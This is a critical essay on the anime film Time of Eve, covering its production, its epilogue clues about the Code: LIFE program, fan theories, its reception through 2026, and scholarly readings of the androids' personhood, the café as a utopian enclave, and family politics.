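The film opened in Tokyo and Osaka on 6 March 2010 and runs for 106 minutes. Yoshiura told A. H. that when the producer first suggested it, he didn't think it could be done because he had written six independent stories. Joining them end to end wouldn't work, so he cut some scenes and added others, hoping the audience wouldn't notice the joins. He was later glad of the film because more people saw the story that way. Ganriki noticed the joins and thought they slowed the film in places.

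The film adds little new footage. A viewer posting as Megiddo in the forum thread for Anime News Network's *The Mike Toole Show* estimated that it amounts to a few minutes of linking animation, plus still pictures of Nagi's past that run over the ending theme. Yuki Kajiura wrote the song, which is also new, and the group Kalafina performed it. A short animated epilogue follows the credits.

Those last minutes, together with clues in the main story, suggest where the café came from. In the main story, Setoro, a regular who usually sits reading, reports on the café to a Dr. Ashimori, and the two discuss a scientist named Shiotsuki, who created an artificial intelligence called Code: LIFE. Someone shut it down, but it is active again and spreading among androids. Setoro also sees a picture of the girl who was hurt in the Tokisaka Incident, and she is clearly Nagi. In the epilogue, Nagi comes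 home to a man at a computer and tells him he should be happy, because his "children" are laughing along with humans. According to the Eve no Jikan Wiki, he is anxious "since Ashimori broke her", and this is the third or fourth time they have had to move and set up a new café. The pictures over the credits show him designing the electronic sign for the entrance.

The rest is inference, and some inferences are safer than others. The man is very probably Shiotsuki. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the credits suggest that he is Nagi's father or guardian. The wiki suggests that he and Ashimori fell out over what androids are for, but it labels this as conjecture and doesn't identify "her". Other fans have gone much further. In their reconstruction, Sammy was the prototype of a more expressive kind of android. Ashimori was forced to destroy her and regretted it, colleagues repaired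 her, and Ashimori secretly let her live with Rikuo's family. Mobs destroyed the earlier cafés, and the sign at the entrance now broadcasts a program that loosens the controls on androids. The pictures may be compatible with all this, but they don't establish it. One fan chronology puts the Tokisaka Incident eight years before the story, when Nagi was five, which would mean she is only thirteen when she owns the café.

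The clues about Code: LIFE affect how we interpret the androids' feelings. Ganriki had assumed that these emerged naturally from the androids' design. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Shiotsuki's program seems to be deepening their consciousness. If so, Akiko's chatter and Sammy's worries would be partly a person's doing. The feelings could still be real, but they would be less accidental. The theory about the sign might explain how Tex could say more than the Laws allowed, but it doesn't explain why he goes quiet again a minute later in the same café.

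Elements of Madness found all this frustrating. The film begins with the mystery of who is sending messages to androids and never properly resolves it, and the reviewer had to look up Nagi and Shiotsuki to fill in some of the gaps.

In his last line, a voice-over, Rikuo says that a lot more happened to him afterwards, "but that's for another story", which strongly suggests a sequel. Japan Media Arts Festival's *Yoshiura Yasuhiro*, a profile of the director, describes the film as "the complete first season", which also implies a second. Yoshiura did write one further piece himself, a short story called "act0.5: SAME". Hodgkins (2013), in *New Time of Eve Kickstarter Stretch Goal Includes Fan Book*, reported that the story is in the booklet with the Japanese Blu-ray and that an international edition would include it.

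In February 2014, A. H. asked Yoshiura about going back to the world of the café. Yoshiura said he was thinking about it but had no good ideas at the moment, and he couldn't return without a good story because people told him the story was what made *Time of Eve* good. Megiddo recalled him saying several times that there was more to tell. In December 2024, when the film and the series came out again on Blu-ray, Elements of Madness still found no reports of a new story.

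## How the work has been received and interpreted (2008 to 2026)

The online episodes had drawn more than three million views before the film opened in March 2010. That year the series won a Tokyo Anime Award in the original video animation category, and festivals in Pusan and New York later selected the film.

Fans largely funded the international edition. In May 2013 the producers asked for $18,000 on Kickstarter towards a Blu-ray. Loveridge (2013) reported in *Time of Eve BD Raises US$215,433, Hires NYAV Post for Dub* that the campaign met its goal in less than 24 hours and raised $215,433 from 2,711 people. The average was about $79 each, so the following was probably small and very keen. The campaign also passed its target for an English dub. Michael Sinterniklaas, who voices Masaki in the dub, produced it at the studio NYAV Post. The American distributor AnimEigo released the series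 and the film on Blu-ray on 10 December 2024.

Reviews of *Time of Eve* are mostly warm. AnimEigo's press release, in Anime News Network's *AnimEigo Announces Time of Eve Blu-Ray Home Media Debut* (2024), calls it a "critical darling", though distributors tend to praise the titles they sell.

### Coffee, conversation and old themes

The reviewer in Moria Reviews' *Time of Eve (2010)* admits that the film is slow and seems to consist of people drinking coffee and making polite conversation, but says their stories soon became fascinating. One favourite is the old robot's visit in episode 4. He seems about to drink a cup of coffee that could blow his circuits, and the boys can't decide whether to stop him by breaking the house rule, which is usually a matter of manners.

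Ganriki's reviewer liked the modest scale, which would suit a one-set stage play, and was relieved by how Yoshiura handles Sammy. The reviewer had cringed at the opening, expecting a Pygmalion story, in which a man gets the artificial woman of his dreams. But Rikuo has no such interest in her, and the story is about her gaining dignity in his eyes and perhaps her own.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the anime strong and subdued, with touching moments, but finds the animation unremarkable and the themes familiar. It suggests the anime was influenced by *Yokohama Kaidashi Kikō*, another anime in which an android spends her days at a café. Moria Reviews also found references to *Blade Runner* and to *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot".

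Moria Reviews nevertheless calls the film "post-Asimovian", arguing that Asimov wrote logical puzzles about loopholes in the Laws, while Yoshiura has moved on to how humans and machines might live together. That seems about half right. The plot of episode 2 depends on whether the Laws forbid lying, and the plot of episode 6 on which order Tex must obey. Asimov could have used either, but his characters have a different reason for solving the puzzle. The engineers in "Runaround" need to know why their robot is circling so that they can get selenium, while Masaki gets his friend back for about a minute when he works out why Tex is speaking.

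The reviewer adds that Asimov never cared this much about peaceful understanding, which overlooks "Robbie", the first story in *I, Robot*. A mother decides that her young daughter is too attached to her mute robot nursemaid and gets rid of him. The girl pines for him until they meet again and he saves her life. Masaki's childhood is much the same, except that his father keeps the robot and takes away its voice.

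### The café as a political experiment

The most detailed interpretation of the film is Nakamura's 2017 thesis chapter, which treats the café as a "utopian enclave", a term from the American literary theorist Fredric Jameson. Jameson sees a utopia more as a way of making people notice that their own society could be different than as a blueprint for a perfect one. An enclave is a small part of society that has become separate from the rest, so the usual pressures don't apply there. It is too small and closed to threaten anyone and looks politically powerless, but people inside can try out arrangements that would be unthinkable elsewhere.

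Nakamura thinks the café qualifies because it is physically and socially separate, and because its customers can experience another kind of relationship between humans and androids. Comparing that relationship with the one outside matters as much as experiencing it. Rikuo grew up giving Sammy orders in the kitchen and had nothing to compare this with. After he chats with Akiko, what he thought was the nature of androids starts to look like a local custom.

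The chapter then uses Foucault to explain why such customs are so hard to see. The Three Laws and the ring requirement are power in the ordinary sense, since an authority sets rules that others must obey. The android-holic label leads people to police themselves instead. Their watchfulness makes the disorder seem more real, which gives the experts and the news more to talk about. Rikuo, for example, doesn't need to be forbidden to be kind to Sammy, because he already worries about what it might mean about him if he is.

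If power works through everyday habits, though, a change of habit can be a form of resistance. Nakamura follows this change in Rikuo from his talk with Rina to his conversation at school with Masaki, who coldly tells him that he has changed. Yoshiura films the two boys from uneven heights and tilts the frame, as if their friendship were off balance. Rikuo has brought an attitude from the café to school, where it strains the friendship.

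Nakamura contrasts this with Karl Marx and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who both describe an end state for emancipation. For Marx it is a society without capitalist domination, and for Habermas it is a discussion in which everyone can speak freely. Nagi has no such end state in mind. She says the café exists through everyone's minds, and she wants to see how far the circle can grow. This reading fits the ending well, since Tex is silent again, the Committee has only postponed its investigation and another customer walks in.

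### Six conditions for being a person

Nakamura also draws on "Conditions of Personhood", a 1976 essay by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett sets out six conditions that anything must meet to be a person, and Nakamura finds that the androids seem to meet almost all of them. The chapter doesn't go through them one at a time, but the story has evidence that bears on each:

1. **Rationality.** Sammy realises that her trips to the café would upset Rikuo, and hides them.
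2. **Intentionality**, which here means that one can explain what somebody does by what they believe and want. Koji spends time with Rina because he wants to be a better boyfriend to his owner and believes Rina is a human he can learn from.
3. **A particular relation to others.** Others have to take a certain attitude to the candidate and treat it as a person. The café's customers do this for androids, but hardly anyone outside does.
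4. **Mutuality.** The candidate must be able to return that attitude. Akiko wonders what humans think of her.
5. **Language.** The androids can all talk, though Tex is under orders not to.
6. **Consciousness**, of a special kind that Dennett connects with reflecting on one's own wants and conduct. Sammy worries about whether the things she does are right or wrong.

Nakamura doesn't say which condition the androids fail, but the obvious candidate is the third, being treated as a person. That is an odd condition to fail, because it depends on other people. If it is part of being a person, a society can keep androids from qualifying just by refusing to treat them as people, and an owner who insists that his android is only an appliance makes his claim a little truer. The café's rule gives androids this treatment, which they don't get elsewhere.

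Dennett doesn't think meeting all six conditions would settle whether someone is a person. He argues that "person" is partly a moral term, so calling someone a person involves a judgement about how others should treat them, which a list of abilities can't determine. On this view, the ring the law requires over Sammy's head shows how she was made, but how people then treat her is a moral choice.

### Who gets free

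Ganriki compares the androids in the café to servants who loosen their ties once the master has gone home. Like most such servants, Sammy later goes back to work. Nakamura finds resistance mainly in Rikuo, who is an owner, but it is less clear what the androids gain.

Mihaela Mihailova, a scholar of animation, is much more sceptical about this in an essay for the blog Animation Studies. The essay starts with Innovation 25, a growth strategy that a Japanese government committee drafted in 2007. It portrayed a fictional family living happily with a household robot, Inobe-kun, whose main job was to help the mother with chores and care. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson objected that the plan used robots to reinforce traditional values, including the patriarchal extended family. *Time of Eve* began a year later, and its robots also fill in for relatives who are absent or inattentive.

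Mihailova's main example is Tex. After the father's order, he keeps doing Masaki's chores but can no longer comfort him, which reduces him to the machine equivalent of an obedient housewife. The reunion encourages viewers to see him as a person, and the marks on his face even look like tear stains. But his revolt is brief, and he never goes beyond what his programming allows. Mihailova concludes that the film upholds a conservative picture of the family, in which robots can be happy as long as they remain carers.

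Mihailova is right about how the scene works, since Tex speaks when the First Law allows it. The conclusion about the film's politics needs more support, because a director can show an unjust order without approving of it. Masaki's father causes most of the misery in the episode, and few viewers are likely to want him to get his way. Rikuo also expects Tex to talk someday. Mihailova could fairly answer that Tex would still need the father's permission to do so.

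The other androids support Mihailova's case better than Tex does. Sammy wants to make a good cup of coffee, Koji came to the café to please his owner, and Shimei is devoted to bringing up Chie. The two who have lost their owners, Rina and the old robot, are the worst off. The story gives androids little reason to leave domestic service. Some things in it serve no household, such as Koji and Rina's affection for each other, but these exceptions are small and private, and none of them changes the androids' duties.

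Nakamura better explains why the story spends so much time on Rikuo's embarrassment, and why being a little kinder to Sammy feels significant. Mihailova better explains why the androids have the same duties at the end of the film as at the start. Both can be right, because owners can change their minds a great deal without giving anything up.

### Yoshiura on difference

In 2022 Yoshiura told Ishizawa that fundamentally different things can never completely understand each other, and that it would be dangerous to think a robot is no different from a human. This might surprise people who take the house rule as his message. In his view, people should accept that the robot exists as a robot and never try to push it out. He thinks the trouble starts when people try to make everyone like themselves, because they may then reject whatever remains different.

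This is hard to reconcile with a café where nobody may distinguish between humans and robots. Akiko says she has to look human to keep the rule. By Yoshiura's standard, this looks rather like assimilation, since androids have to turn off their rings and beeps but no human has to pretend to be a machine.

The best defence of the rule is that it governs how customers behave, not what they believe. Some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen because they think judges will listen better if they can't see who is playing, not because they think all violinists are the same. Nagi's customers are likewise free to believe what they want about androids, and Akiko says in the café that humans and androids are quite different inside. If her ring had been on when they met, Rikuo would probably have given her one-word commands and never heard this.

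But an orchestra takes the screen down once it has hired someone. Yoshiura's own example of good behaviour is *Finding Nemo* (2003), the Pixar film about a young clownfish with one small fin, whose friends can see the fin but never exclude him because of it. Rikuo reaches that point in episode 6, when he agrees with Masaki that Sammy is a houseroid and still takes her concern for Masaki seriously. By then he no longer needs the café's rule. The rule fits Yoshiura's view as a way to get people to that point, but would contradict it as a permanent arrangement for everyone.

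One shouldn't rely too heavily on these remarks, which Yoshiura made more than a decade after finishing the film. In the same interview, he says that he doesn't set out to make films about failures of communication and that he has no idea why the subject keeps coming up.

### Whether the story assumes its answer

Nearly everyone who interprets *Time of Eve* assumes that the androids have feelings. Nakamura writes that they do have empathy, Mihailova that they are fully capable of emotion, and Ganriki that they have "a sort of emergent sentience". A sceptic could object that Yoshiura has settled the hardest question in advance. Someone who meets a machine that sounds sad has to decide whether it is sad, but the audience gets help because it sees Akiko smile when the boys can't see her and Sammy let down her hair in front of a mirror.

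The drawing style also makes it easier to attribute feelings to the androids. Nakamura notes that in the café Rikuo, a human, and Akiko, an android, both blush with the same red cheek lines that anime uses for strong feeling. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction criticizes the animation for making all the characters look a little like androids, but this resemblance arguably also makes the androids look human. Viewers who already attribute feelings to drawn characters are unlikely to stop because one of them is supposed to be a machine.

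Strictly speaking, these scenes still show only behaviour. A smile that nobody sees isn't performed for anyone, but a program could still produce it. Even Sammy's flashbacks in the film might be only recordings. Still, a viewer would have to be stubborn to think that Sammy feels nothing, and Yoshiura doesn't seem to want viewers to doubt her feelings. The objection is basically correct.

Time of Eve assumes that its androids have feelings, and how much this matters depends on what one wants from the story. If the question is whether people would notice those feelings, the assumption does no harm. The story needs androids who feel, just as a story about a wrongful conviction needs an innocent prisoner. The one-word commands, the beeps and the fear of being called an android-holic convincingly explain how everyone could miss what the androids feel.

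The assumption weakens the other side of the argument more. The best reason to worry about android-holics is that they may be giving years of affection to something that can't feel any in return. That reason no longer applies once the audience accepts that Sammy has worries and nightmares, which leaves the Ethics Committee with only its argument about tomatoes. Yoshiura could have made the question harder by including a regular who seemed charming but felt nothing. The closest he comes is the undercover android in episode 6, who was sent to pose as a customer.

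Nakamura's use of Dennett also has a small weakness. The chapter presents the film as a thought experiment in which viewers can ask whether Dennett's six conditions are enough. But viewers never have to check whether the androids are conscious, and consciousness is the condition that would be hardest to check in a real machine.

### From "old sci-fi" to social commentary

Audiences have come to see *Time of Eve* differently as they have learned more about AI. Yoshiura told Ishizawa that he based the film on classic themes at a time when few people believed AI would take anyone's job. Ten years later, people were seeing it as a kind of social commentary, which he found interesting. He describes it as fiction that grew out of his personal interests, whereas he meant his other robot film, *Sing a Bit of Harmony*, to be nearly realistic.

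Over time, writers came to treat the story's artificial intelligence as less speculative. In October 2010, chaostangent treated it as the story's central conceit and distinguished it from robotics, which already existed in machines such as Honda's walking robot ASIMO. Eight years after the series began, Ganriki compared the household androids to the voice assistants Siri and Cortana. The reviewer argued that history had borne out the film, because people were now seriously discussing what to do when automation replaced office work as well as manual work. Irina (2017) opened *Anxiety and Delight in the Time of Eve* by saying that androids would be commonplace "soon, very soon", and that people would then find a way to brand them. In 2024, AnimEigo's press release promoted the story as a reflection on humanity in the era of AI. Otaku no Culture (2024) introduced the release by remarking that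 not everyone had been too concerned about AI when the anime first came out.

Ganriki's comparison with voice assistants is the most exact of these. Anyone who has used a voice assistant would recognize the way Rikuo talks to Sammy, such as when he says "Question" or cancels a question. The other comparisons rest on a looser resemblance between fictional androids and AI in the news.

Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* of the AnimEigo release shows how loosely the film can be interpreted. The reviewer calls the film prescient and opens by comparing its androids to social media bots. But those bots pass for human among people who never agreed to it, whereas everyone in the café has had the chance to read the sign. The reviewer also sees a warning about what happens when people loosen their control over machines. That warning is hard to find in the film, since none of the café's androids injures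 anybody and the child hurt in the Tokisaka Incident was the victim of an anti-robot group.

Perhaps the reviewer expected a warning because so many stories about AI contain one. Yoshiura told Full Frontal that there are already too many such stories, and that he wanted *Sing a Bit of Harmony* to be positive because fiction can sometimes influence reality. Some Japanese science-fiction fans still found the film rather scary.

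Others find *Time of Eve* less timely. Mihailova calls it somewhat dated, though still a useful starting point for thinking about robots in families. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction updated its entry in April 2026 and still lists the themes as familiar for the genre. People told Yoshiura roughly the same thing when the series was new.
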